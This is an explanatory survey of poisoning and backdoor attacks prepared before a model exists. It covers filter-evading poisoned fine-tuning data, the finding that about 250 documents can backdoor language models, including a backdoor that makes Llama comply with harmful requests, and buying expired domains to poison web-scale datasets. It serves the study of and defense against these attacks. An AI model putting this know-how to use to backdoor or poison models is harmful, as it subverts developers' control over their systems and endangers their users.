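# Attacks on machine learning prepared before the model or its training data exists

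## What it means to prepare an attack before the model exists

A precomputed attack on machine learning is one whose reusable part is finished before the victim's model or training data exists. The victim is any organisation that trains or runs a model using the attacker's data, code or tool, and the attacker may never learn its name. Such attacks are possible because nearly all developers build machine-learning systems with a supply chain of outside material, including web text, software libraries, compilers and ready-made models.

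Suppose someone publishes a fixed set of a few hundred web pages today, each with an odd phrase followed by gibberish. Over the next year, a web crawler collects the pages. One company downloads the crawl, cleans it and trains a chatbot on it. Some months later, a second company downloads the same crawl, cleans it a little differently and trains a larger model with another design. If both models now produce gibberish whenever a user types the odd phrase, the attacker has compromised both with the same pages, which were finished before either model existed.

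The two companies are invented, but real companies do train models on a shared source. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives billions of web pages, lists models from OpenAI, Google and Meta among those trained on its data. It also cites a 2024 Mozilla Foundation study, which found that at least 64% of 47 large language models published between 2019 and 2023 used filtered versions of the archive. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, a trade-press report on a November 2025 investigation by The Atlantic, also names Anthropic, Nvidia and Amazon as users of the archive. An attack can work with a small number of pages. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) produced this gibberish effect with 250 documents in models of several sizes. They put the documents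 directly into the training sets, so they did not test whether documents posted on the web would end up there.

### The training pipeline

Between the web page and the working chatbot lies a series of stages, and most of them take in something from outside.

*Common Corpus* (2025), a paper on an open training set, traces a standard recipe for collecting training data back to OpenAI's GPT-3, which was to process web data on a large scale and then add other digitised sources such as books. Nearly all language models since have followed this recipe. Developers then filter the data. Simple rules remove documents that are very short, very long or full of repetition, and trained classifiers may then judge quality. In the pipeline that *Olmo 3* (2025) documents for an open language model, such rules remove 76% of the pool and a filter for English removes another 2.5%. Pipelines for Common Crawl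 data differ in detail, but *FLUX* (2026) describes their core design as largely homogeneous. A page that survives one company's filtering therefore has a fair chance of surviving another's, although rules that discard three quarters of the pool may well discard the attacker's pages too.

A model's architecture specifies how many layers of computation it has, of what kind, and how they connect. The layers contain weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Their initial values usually come from a pseudorandom number generator, an algorithm that turns a number called the seed into numbers that look random. The training code then feeds in the data in small batches, measures the error on each batch with a formula called the loss function, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. In symbols, it looks for weights Θ that minimise the sum of L(F_Θ(x), z) over all training examples, where x is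 an input, z the right answer, F the architecture and L the loss function. An outsider may have supplied the data, the architecture, the training code or the random number generator. Poisoned data changes x and z, a malicious architecture changes F, malicious training code changes L, and a rigged random number generator changes the initial value of Θ.

A compiler translates the finished model into machine code for a particular chip. The runtime is the software that executes a model's computations during training or use. Because it already runs during training, the order of stages given here is somewhat simplified. Runtimes are hard to close to outsiders. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) explains that no runtime can ship with support for every maker's chips, so runtimes accept third-party extensions, which access the model's numbers directly in memory for speed. Deployment,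 the last stage, is when the model starts to answer real inputs.

*ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) maps the same pipeline in much more detail. It marks 24 points where an attacker could insert a backdoor and 24 where a defender could look for one, but leaves out compilation for training.

### Poisoning, backdoors and their measures

Data poisoning means changing a model's behaviour by placing chosen examples in its training data. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular pattern, phrase or feature, called the trigger. In the opening case, the web pages are the poison, the odd phrase is the trigger, and the gibberish is the hidden behaviour.

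Poisoning and backdoors can each occur without the other, though writers often conflate them because poisoning is the best-known way to make a backdoor. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes a 2008 poisoning attack on spam filters that involved no trigger. The attackers' spam contained long runs of words from legitimate mail, and filters that learned from it began to block legitimate mail as well. Conversely, a malicious compiler can add a backdoor to a model trained on clean data, as Clifford and colleagues did with ImpNet. The taxonomy uses "poisoning" more broadly, for any attack on the training stage, including tampering with code or weights, so readers have to check which sense each paper uses.

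Researchers usually report two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker chose. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. For an image classifier, Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, define both using clean test images. Clean accuracy is the share of these images that the model classifies correctly, and the attack success rate is the share that it assigns to the attacker's class after the trigger is stamped on them. The attacker wants both numbers to be high. The victim's ordinary tests would show a fall in clean accuracy, but they don't reveal a backdoor that leaves it unchanged.

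The definitions change slightly for language models. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues trained a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They counted an output without the trigger towards clean accuracy if it stayed in the same language, whatever its quality. They also measured near-trigger accuracy, the share of inputs with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model did not switch, which tests how precise the backdoor is. Definitions also vary between papers, so comparisons need some care. Clifford and colleagues warn that published success rates are based on different models, datasets and triggers, and some papers count any wrong answer as a success while others require a particular one.

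### Preparation, placement and activation

Every attack of this sort consists of preparation, placement and activation. During preparation, the attacker makes the reusable part by writing the documents, coding the malicious library or choosing the trigger. Placement gets that part into the victim's pipeline. Activation happens when the planted behaviour takes effect, usually because somebody gives the deployed model an input that contains the trigger.

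With the web pages, preparation happens once. Placement happens separately at each company and depends mostly on other people's work, since a crawler has to fetch the pages, a filter has to keep them and a training run has to include them. Activation needs someone who can get the phrase into the deployed model's input, and that person can do it as often as they like. The attacker fully controls only the preparation, so even well-made poisoned documents have no effect if no crawler visits the site.

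Vassilev and colleagues observe that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training data and test data. The attacker has to put the trigger in the training data and again in an input to the trained model. They add that an attacker who controls the source code can do without poisoned data but still needs a triggered input later. The poisoned spam filter, by contrast, misclassifies ordinary mail without any further action by the attacker.

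### Three degrees of advance preparation

Attacks differ in how much of the work the attacker can finish in advance. In a fixed attack, the attacker finishes all of it. The web pages are a fixed attack because nobody rewrites them after learning which companies have collected them. The attacker may have tested them on a surrogate model, which the attacker trains as a stand-in for the victim's unknown model, but every victim receives the same pages.

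An adaptive attack uses fixed code that computes values specific to the victim as it runs. Rahaman and colleagues built one, AiSPY, as a malicious extension for a runtime. An attacker can write the extension using knowledge of the runtime, whose source code is public, without knowing any victim's weights, architecture, training data or settings. Once installed, the extension reads the batches as they pass through memory, the gradients (the corrections that training computes for the weights) and the step counts, and calibrates itself to them. Blind backdoors are also adaptive attacks. They use a malicious loss function, and the attacker who writes it never sees the data. A data poisoner can't adjust the attack in this way and, in Rahaman and colleagues' description, does nothing more after uploading the samples.

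A model-dependent attack cannot be built without the victim's finished model. Gao and colleagues describe attackers who flip bits in a server's memory while it runs a model, which they cannot do until the model's weights exist. They make a similar point about universal adversarial patches, patterns that cause an untampered model to misclassify almost any image. An attacker has to work out such a patch from the model. A backdoor trigger gets its effect from training, so the attacker can choose whatever trigger they like, such as a sticker or a phrase, years before the model exists. This is a large part of why backdoors suit advance preparation.

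Only fixed and adaptive attacks count as precomputed attacks. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong, are a borderline case. Gao and colleagues note that they can transfer between models that do the same task, so an attacker could compute one on a surrogate model and try it on a model that someone trains later. But this attack places nothing in the supply chain and exploits a weakness the victim's model had anyway, so it seems better not to count it.

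### Prepared early, or reaching many victims

The attack in the opening case is prepared early and has many victims, but an attack can have either property without the other.

Souly and colleagues mention that developers often buy data for fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model) from outside contractors, whom an adversary might infiltrate. If a contractor's employee wrote poisoned examples long in advance and delivered them to a single client, the attack would be prepared early but have only one victim. Gao and colleagues review an attack that could reach many people but can't start until the original model is published. The attacker downloads a popular model, works out a trigger that strongly activates chosen neurons inside it, retrains the model to respond to that trigger and redistributes the altered copy.

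Malicious code in a shared library can be prepared before a model exists and can also reach many victims. Of the six kinds of backdoor attack that Gao and colleagues distinguish, code poisoning assumes the least access, since the attacker sees neither the training data nor the architecture. They also expect it to have the largest number of potential victims, though this is a judgement rather than a count of actual victims. An experiment in which one prepared attack works on one later model is evidence that the attack can be prepared in advance, but it doesn't measure how many organisations would use the same material.

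### Where the idea comes from

The idea is older than modern machine learning. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) described a sabotaged compiler for the C programming language. When it compiled the UNIX login program, it added an extra password that Thompson knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have spotted this, so Thompson added a second trick. The C compiler was itself written in C, and when the sabotaged version compiled the compiler's source code, it inserted both tricks into the new copy. Thompson could then compile the sabotaged source once, install the result as the official compiler and delete the tricks from the source. Every later compiler built with the installed one would still contain both tricks, but they would not appear in any source file.

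This persistence relies on an ordinary feature of compilers, which Thompson illustrated with a harmless example. To make the compiler recognise a new symbol for the vertical tab, a programmer writes the tab's numeric code, 11, into the compiler's source and compiles it once. The programmer can then remove the number from the source, because the compiled compiler supplies it. Thompson credited the idea of the attack to an Air Force review of an early version of the Multics operating system, and concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." *ML models must also think about trusting trust*, a post by the ImpNet researchers on Light Blue Touchpaper, applies the lesson to machine learning. They argue that trust in a model requires provenance (a verifiable record of where an artefact came from and how it was made) for the model, the compiler, the training data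 and even the order of the batches.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) was the first well-known account of backdoors in what it called the model supply chain. It considered a user who pays someone else to train a model and accepts it if its accuracy on held-out data is high enough. A malicious trainer has to produce a model that passes this check but misbehaves on triggered inputs. Gao and colleagues date an earlier neural-network backdoor to 2013, and another group also published a similar attack in 2017.

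Gu and colleagues began with handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. They tested all 90 ways of making a model mistake one digit for another. At most 0.09% of triggered images failed to get the attacker's label, and the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. They then trained traffic-sign detectors to classify a stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed-limit sign. This worked on 90% to 94% of triggered signs, depending on the sticker. Average accuracy on clean images was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a detector trained without the attack. A detector also classified a real stop sign near their office as a speed-limit sign when it had a yellow Post-it note on it.

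This attacker trained the model and could alter the data, the training settings or the weights directly. That is far more power than someone has who writes web pages for unknown models to train on. In a last experiment, the attacker had less control, because a user downloaded the backdoored detector for US signs and retrained part of it on clean images of Swedish signs. The Swedish model scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger sticker. The same sticker lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points in a model retrained from a clean US detector. The attacker could have affected everyone who downloaded the backdoored detector, but needed a finished model to upload.

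## Why poisoned data made once can work on models not yet trained

An attacker who supplies only data does not control the victim's architecture, starting weights or batch order. The victim may choose these long after the attacker has finished, so the poison has to work whatever they are. Researchers have found two ways to make such poison. The attacker can optimise it on surrogate models and hope that the victim's model reacts the same way, or write many examples in which a fixed trigger precedes a fixed response. The second method needs no surrogate because most models will learn such a simple pattern.

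### Optimised poison

The best-known early results concern images. In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) wanted a model to classify one particular photograph of a bird as a dog. They altered some of the dog pictures in the training set so slightly that a person would still label them as dogs. Researchers call this clean-label poisoning, and inspectors can easily miss it because every label is correct. The attack used no trigger and did not change the bird photograph.

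Finding the right alterations is an optimisation problem with two levels:

X_p* = argmin over X_p of L_adv(x_t, y_adv; Θ*(X_p))

where Θ*(X_p) = argmin over Θ of L_train(X_c ∪ X_p, Y; Θ)

X_p stands for the poisoned images, X_c for the clean ones, Y for their labels, x_t for the target photograph and y_adv for the label the attacker wants it to get. The second line is ordinary training on the clean and poisoned images together, which would give the victim's model the weights Θ*. The first line defines the best poison as the one that makes a model with those weights misclassify the target as y_adv. To solve this exactly, the attacker would have to trace the effect of every poisoned pixel through about 100,000 training steps, which would take far more memory than a computer has.

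MetaPoison therefore simulates only two training steps at a time. It trains a partly trained surrogate for two steps on data that include the poison, measures how close the surrogate is to classifying the bird as a dog, and adjusts the poisoned pixels to bring the surrogate closer. It repeats this cycle 60 times. Huang and colleagues used 24 surrogates at once, each at a different stage of training, and restarted a surrogate from new random weights whenever it finished training. They had found that if they trained the poison and a network together, the poison became tailored to the network's late weights and no longer worked on a newly initialized one. The attacker doesn't know the victim's weights, so the method averages over many sets of weights that the victim might have. Making 500 poisoned images took about six hours on one graphics processor.

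In their best-known result, Huang and colleagues altered 1% of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and newly trained networks misclassified the target 90% of the time. The poison kept most of its effect when the victim used a different learning rate or batch size. It also transferred between three architectures, though unevenly. Poison made on ResNet20 worked much better on VGG13 than poison made on VGG13 did on ResNet20. They then uploaded poisoned data to Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that hid its architecture and training settings from customers. The attack succeeded more than 15% of the time with as little as 0.5% of the data poisoned.

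### Matching gradients

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, found a much cheaper method. Training moves the weights in a direction given by the gradient of the loss. If the attacker could slip the target image into the training set with the wrong label, its gradient would push the model towards the mistake. Clean-label poisoning rules that out, so the attacker instead alters correctly labelled images until their combined gradient points the same way. The quantity to minimise is

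B(Δ, Θ) = 1 − cos(g_target, g_poison)

where g_target = ∇_Θ L(F(x_t, Θ), y_adv) and g_poison = Σ ∇_Θ L(F(x_i + Δ_i, Θ), y_i).

Δ_i is the small change to the i-th poisoned image, and the cosine is 1 when the two gradients have the same direction. The method ignores their lengths, which vary greatly during training. The attacker takes one trained surrogate, keeps its weights Θ fixed, adjusts the images for 250 steps from each of eight random starting points, and keeps the best result.

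Gradient alignment helps to explain why poison can work on a model that does not exist yet. Geiping and colleagues proved that if the gradient of the victim's training loss stays aligned with the gradient of the attacker's loss, and the training steps are small enough, each step also reduces the attacker's loss. But the attacker arranges the alignment for only one set of weights, and the proof does not guarantee that it will persist at the weights the victim passes through. In an experiment, however, the alignment stayed positive on average throughout the training of a new ResNet-18 on poisoned data.

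The method could poison ImageNet, a collection of over a million images, in less than four GPU hours. The researchers estimated that MetaPoison would need more than 500 GPU days to do the same.

The transfer results were mixed. On a CIFAR-10 benchmark with 1% of the data poisoned, poison made on a single ResNet-18 succeeded in 45% of trials on newly trained models of the same type, 36% on MobileNet-V2 and only 8% on VGG11. With poison made on six surrogate models, two of each architecture, the rates were 49%, 38% and 35%. So one batch of poison can work on several architectures, but the large improvement on VGG11 came after VGG11 was added to the surrogates, which gives little evidence about architectures that don't exist yet. On Cloud AutoML, models trained on a poisoned ImageNet gave the attacker's label as the top answer in one run out of five.

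These experiments also gave the attacker some access to the victim's training data. MetaPoison's formula includes the clean images X_c, and its surrogates were trained on the same collection as the victims. Gradient matching needs only the images to be poisoned and a trained network, but its surrogates were also generally trained on the victim's dataset. The results are therefore good evidence that poison can be made before the model, but weaker evidence that optimised poison can be made before the rest of the training data.

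### Newer tests of transfer

Both methods are now several years old, and more recent tests cover other kinds of model and other uses of a surrogate.

Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, extended gradient matching to language models. They wanted to help dataset owners find out later whether somebody had trained on their data. The owner picks a secret prompt and a random secret response, then optimises other texts so that their gradients imitate those of the secret pair. The pair itself never appears in the training data. Text is harder to optimise than images because words can't be adjusted by small amounts. The researchers therefore optimised the probability of each possible token (a word or piece of a word) at each position, then drew tokens from those probabilities.

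The poison was made on one trained model and tested on others trained from scratch with different starting weights. Poisoning 0.003% of the training tokens was enough to make a model with 360 million weights rank the secret responses among its likely answers far more often than expected by chance. The owner has to know the victim's architecture and its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, which is a lot to assume when the poison is meant for unknown future models.

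For an ordinary backdoor, an attacker can also use a surrogate just to choose which examples to poison. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) tested this with several text classifiers. Examples chosen with BERT, RoBERTa or DistilBERT, three related transformer models, worked well on all three, but those chosen with an LSTM, an older kind of network, generally worked less well on transformers.

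*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) bears on the same question for larger language models, though it does not study attacks. It ranks training examples by their influence on a one-billion-parameter model, rewrites the top and bottom examples, and trains other models on the result. The ranking remained useful for substantially larger models and for other model families. It sometimes worked better than the larger model's own ranking and sometimes worse, and nobody yet seems able to predict when it will do better.

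These results suggest that surrogates work best when they resemble the victim. It is less clear whether optimisation is worth the effort. As a comparison, Bouaziz and colleagues put the secret prompt and response directly into the training data. This implanted the secret more effectively than any other method they tried, but the victim could find the text or block the model from repeating it.

### A fixed trigger and a fixed response

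The simple approach needs no surrogate models because the training examples contain the whole behaviour. A model trained to predict text will learn to produce gibberish after the trigger if the two appear together often enough in its training data, whatever its initial weights.

Souly and colleagues measured how often poisoned text must appear for an attack to work. As of October 2025, theirs were the largest poisoning experiments on pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using a computing budget well. They also trained versions of the two smaller models on half and on twice that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. Each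 poisoned document began with ordinary text, continued with the trigger and ended in random tokens. They ran every combination three times, which made 72 models.

The backdoor was tested by adding the trigger to 300 prompts and measuring how much the perplexity of the output rose. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, and a rise of more than 50 meant visibly degraded output. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and this made no clear difference.

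They found the same pattern with two other behaviours. For the switch from English to German, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point, and varied the share of poisoned samples from 0.1% to 5%. Success depended on how many poisoned samples the model had been trained on so far, and hardly at all on their share. However, the model needed more poisoned samples when many of them fell into the same batch, perhaps because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate weight updates.

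In the remaining experiments, Souly and colleagues used fine-tuning to give Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, a given number of poisoned examples worked about as well as before. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

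The experiments tested only simple behaviours, and a more elaborate one, such as an agent sabotaging a task under particular conditions, might need more poisoned examples. The result for pretraining from scratch covers a single behaviour, and the number of poisoned documents it requires lies between 100 and 250. The largest training set held 260 billion tokens, while some developers now train on trillions. The experiments also did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic safety training.

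### Why a threshold in documents matters

Before this work, researchers usually assumed that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used 0.1% in 2024. At that rate, an attacker would need about 7,000 documents of the length used here to poison the 600-million-parameter model and about 155,000 to poison the 13-billion-parameter one. An attacker who prepared the documents in advance would therefore have to guess the size of the victim's training set, and 7,000 documents would be far too few if the victim trained the larger model.

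An attacker who needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, rather than a fixed share of the corpus, doesn't have to know how big the corpus will be. If 250 documents are enough for a corpus of 12 billion tokens and also for one of 260 billion, the same 250 can poison models trained on either. The attacker could publish more than 250 to allow for those that crawlers miss and filters remove. Larger corpora may even be easier to poison, as Souly and colleagues point out, since they take in material from more places while the number of documents required stays about the same.

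The reason the threshold holds is less clear. More clean data should dilute the poison, but larger models need fewer examples to learn from, and the two effects may roughly cancel out. If so, the rule depends on models and datasets growing together, though results from smaller models trained on half or twice the usual amount of text suggest that they need not grow in exact proportion.

The rule doesn't extend to every kind of harm. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how corrupted text damages a language model's general quality without a trigger. They measured Δ, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text compared with clean models trained in the same way. Δ approximately followed a power law, Δ ≈ Cε^a, where ε is the poisoned fraction of the data and C and a are fitted constants. Because this damage grows with the poisoned fraction,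 an attacker would need far more material to cause it in a model trained on a larger corpus.

A plausible reason for the difference is that if a rare trigger phrase never occurs in ordinary text, training on more ordinary text doesn't teach the model to unlearn its response to that phrase. Clean data does cover the inputs that general quality depends on, so it directly counteracts poison meant to lower that quality.

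### A fixed trigger for images

In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to get the benefits of a simple trigger with clean-label images. This is harder than with mislabelled images, because a model can learn the label "dog" from the dog in the picture and may ignore the trigger.

They reasoned that a good trigger should stand out from the ways in which natural images vary. They therefore looked for the pattern δ that maximises δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, where Σ describes how pixel values vary together across images. Because the attacker has no data from which to estimate Σ, the method instead uses the general assumption that neighbouring pixels in natural images tend to be similar. The best pattern under this assumption is a faint checkerboard in which every pixel differs from its neighbours. An attacker can work out this trigger without any images or a surrogate model.

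They altered 20 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 and trained six architectures from scratch:

| Victim architecture | Type | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | convolutional | 98.8% |
| ResNet-18 | convolutional | 95.7% |
| VGG16 | convolutional | 92.1% |
| MobileNetV3 | convolutional | 89.1% |
| CCT | transformer | 50.2% |
| ViT-Small | transformer | 35.8% |

With 100 altered images, the rates for the two transformers rose to 76.1% and 53.6%. These two models also had the lowest clean accuracy, and Yang and colleagues suggest that they had too little data to learn either the task or the backdoor well. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned three larger pretrained models, including one transformer, on a different dataset, and the rates were between 79% and 85%. That took 520 altered images, or 40% of the target class.

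They also compared the checkerboard trigger with nine earlier clean-label attacks on ResNet-18, giving any attack that needed a surrogate model one with the same architecture as the victim. With 20 altered images, eight of the nine had success rates of about 10% or less. Twenty images may have been too few for methods designed to alter more, and on the harder dataset an attack that edits the content of images did better than the checkerboard. Still, the checkerboard, which comes from a formula worked out without data, beat most of the optimised triggers.

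However, only the trigger is ready in advance. The attacker in these experiments still had to add it to pictures from the victim's own dataset.

### Poison that filters cannot find

A filter may remove simple poison because documents that end in gibberish look odd. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) made poisoned fine-tuning data that looks entirely ordinary.

The poisoned data started from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions for training assistants. A "teacher" model, either Gemma 3 or GPT-4.1, wrote short answers to the instructions after being told to love a particular target, which was Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. A filter then removed every answer that mentioned the target, using about 100 search patterns per target and a second language model that rated each answer three times. The remaining answers were bland. For example,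 one in the United Kingdom set converts a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

The method builds on subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. In subliminal learning, one model picks up another's preferences from apparently unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different families, so it would be a poor basis for reusable poison. But when Draganov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 on their poisoned answers, the preference transferred between families in nearly all combinations. They measured success by asking each model for its favourite in some category, such as religion, in 50 different wordings and counting how often it named the target. Models fine-tuned on clean answers almost never named it.

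Later tests covered three more models, all fine-tuned on answers from Gemma 3. Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time and Catholicism 12%. Llama-3.1-8B scored 74% and 40%. Gemma 4, a generation newer than Gemma 3, scored 6% and 38%. The attack can work on models that did not generate the data, but its strength is hard to predict.

The experiments covered eleven ways of treating the data before training, including a control that removed samples at random. The table gives the share of questions on which GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after fine-tuning on Gemma 3's answers.

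| Treatment of the data | How it works | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal (control) | drops 10% of samples | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequency, basic | drops samples with unusually common words | 72% | 84% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequency, informed | compares the words with a clean version of the same data | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Model as judge, basic | looks for suspicious themes | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% |
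| Model as judge, informed | knows the target and the method | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Paraphrasing | rewrites every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Activation clustering | looks for unusual samples in a numerical representation of the text | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Spectral signatures | same approach, different statistic | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| SPECTRE | same approach, different statistic | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% |
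| Isolation forest | same approach, different statistic | 50% | 68% | 76% | 32% |
| Trained classifier | learns from known poisoned samples | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

The word-frequency filters and the judges each caught less than 6% of the poisoned samples, and they flagged clean samples about as often. But the basic versions of both caught every poisoned sample in a conventional backdoor dataset that used an odd inserted word, so both methods were reasonable. The classifier removed the Stalin preference completely, but it had trained on poisoned samples for exactly the four targets in use, which a real defender wouldn't have.

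Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions from paraphrasing as marginal, but that seems to understate the effect on GPT-4.1 Mini, where paraphrasing cut the rate by half or more for three targets, although the rate for the United Kingdom rose. On GPT-4.1, paraphrasing had less effect on most targets. Paraphrasing seems to weaken the attack often, but it can't be relied on to stop it.

The attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned samples, not their number, which limits its reuse. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean samples worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. In the main experiments every sample was poisoned. Mixing the same data into a much larger clean set would probably dilute the effect, so one batch would probably not work for training sets of every size, whereas Souly and colleagues' documents might. The general preference has no trigger,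 so it may compete with clean data much as general quality does, but nobody has tested this explanation. The researchers also made a version in which mentions of Reagan triggered the preference for Catholicism. It too survived the informed judge and paraphrasing, but they tested only one mixture, half poisoned and half clean.

### Nightshade and its removal

Some artists have good reason to poison models they know nothing about. Nightshade, a free tool from researchers at the University of Chicago, is meant to make it costly to train on art without permission. Artists use it to make small changes to their images before posting them online. If a text-to-image model trains on enough of these images, it learns false associations, and a request for a dog might produce a cat. Artists can't know who will collect their images or what models those people will train, so they have to prepare the poison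 in advance.

Developers can respond after the images are published. LightShed, which Foerster and colleagues presented in 2025, detects and removes such changes. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that LightShed trains a network to ignore a picture's content and reconstruct only the pattern that the protection tool added. If the reconstructed pattern is complex enough to pass a threshold, LightShed treats the image as protected and subtracts the pattern. The method works on changes made by several tools, including changes like Nightshade's, even after moderate further editing of the images. It succeeds because the tools' changes have a regular structure that a network can learn.

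Poison made in advance generally gives the developer time to respond before training starts. Once somebody has downloaded the images, the attacker, in this case the artist, can't update those copies, but the developer can still study the tool and build a remover.

### Where transfer fails

Differences in data processing alone can spoil optimised poison. Geiping and colleagues used a single surrogate model to make poison that succeeded in every trial when the victim trained on the images unaltered. When the victim randomly cropped and flipped the images, which is standard practice, the success rate fell to 32.5%. It rose to 91.25% when they included the same operations in the optimisation. An attacker can therefore prepare for processing they expect, but less easily for a step the victim invents later. These figures come from ten targets with eight victims each, so they are rather imprecise.

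Whether poisoned data works also depends on how the victim trains the model. An older technique, feature collision, alters a training image until a particular network represents it in almost the same way as the target. It suits fine-tuning, where that representation changes little. When Geiping and colleagues tested it on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, it succeeded in 1.25% of trials, compared with 90% for gradient matching. Differentially private training weakens gradient matching by adding noise so that no single example has much influence. But the noise needed to push the attack's success below 15% also reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by over 20%, so few victims would choose it as a defense. For Phantom Transfer, Draganov and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and left reinforcement learning as an open question.

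Finally, an attack may depend on a particular model's preferences about the target, which an attacker can't check before the model exists. GPT-4.1 failed to produce effective pro-Stalin data, possibly because it wouldn't adopt the role. Draganov and colleagues tested the attack with 30 public figures as targets, and it tended to work better for those the model already favored, most clearly in smaller models.

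Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, found something similar for images. They ran gradient matching against 100 pictures of planes, trying to make models misclassify each picture as each of the nine other classes. The average success rate was 79%, but the attack always worked in 59% of the cases and worked less than 40% of the time in 17%. The hard targets were mostly pictures that clean models classify correctly from early in training and across many random starts. The success rate was 47% for the planes that clean models recognised most consistently and 94% for those they recognised least consistently. On a VGG-13 network, it was 9% to 22% for the hardest pictures and 100% for the easiest.

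An attacker who can choose any target may pick an easy one, but someone who needs a scanner to pass one particular suitcase must use surrogate models to estimate how hard that target is. Xu and colleagues also gave their attacker full knowledge of the victim's data, architecture and training method. Citing a 2021 benchmark, they note that success drops severely when the attacker must rely on surrogates instead.

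## How poisoned web pages reach many training sets

Souly and colleagues put their 250 documents directly into the training sets, but an attacker on the open web depends on other people to collect the poison. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) noted that a very large literature assumes the attacker can change the data, and asked whether an outsider could do so with real datasets. They found two ways, which exploit how people publish and copy datasets. Later work deals with the harder case of an attacker who doesn't know which pages anyone will collect.

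### Web addresses that change hands

The maintainers of many large image datasets publish only an index, which lists a web address and a caption for each image, because hosting the images would cost too much or raise privacy and copyright problems. Anyone who wants to train on the dataset runs a program that downloads the images from their original sites. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million images.

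The index stays the same for years, but the images at the addresses it lists can change. In split-view poisoning, the maintainer saw one image at an address and later downloaders receive another. An attacker can arrange this by buying expired domains. When an owner stops paying to renew a domain name, anyone else can register it and decide what its addresses return. Copies of the dataset made before the purchase are safe, but every later download fetches the poison, so the attacker doesn't need to know who will download the dataset or when.

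In 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets to see which had expired and which of those were for sale. The last column of the table gives the smallest share of images that an attacker with $1,000 could have controlled.

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Controllable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |
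| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% |

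For $60, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of either LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or COYO-700M. Older datasets are generally more exposed, but new ones are also vulnerable. COYO-700M was released during the study, and on that day an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of it for under $1,000. Collecting the dataset had taken nearly a year, and some domains expired during that time.

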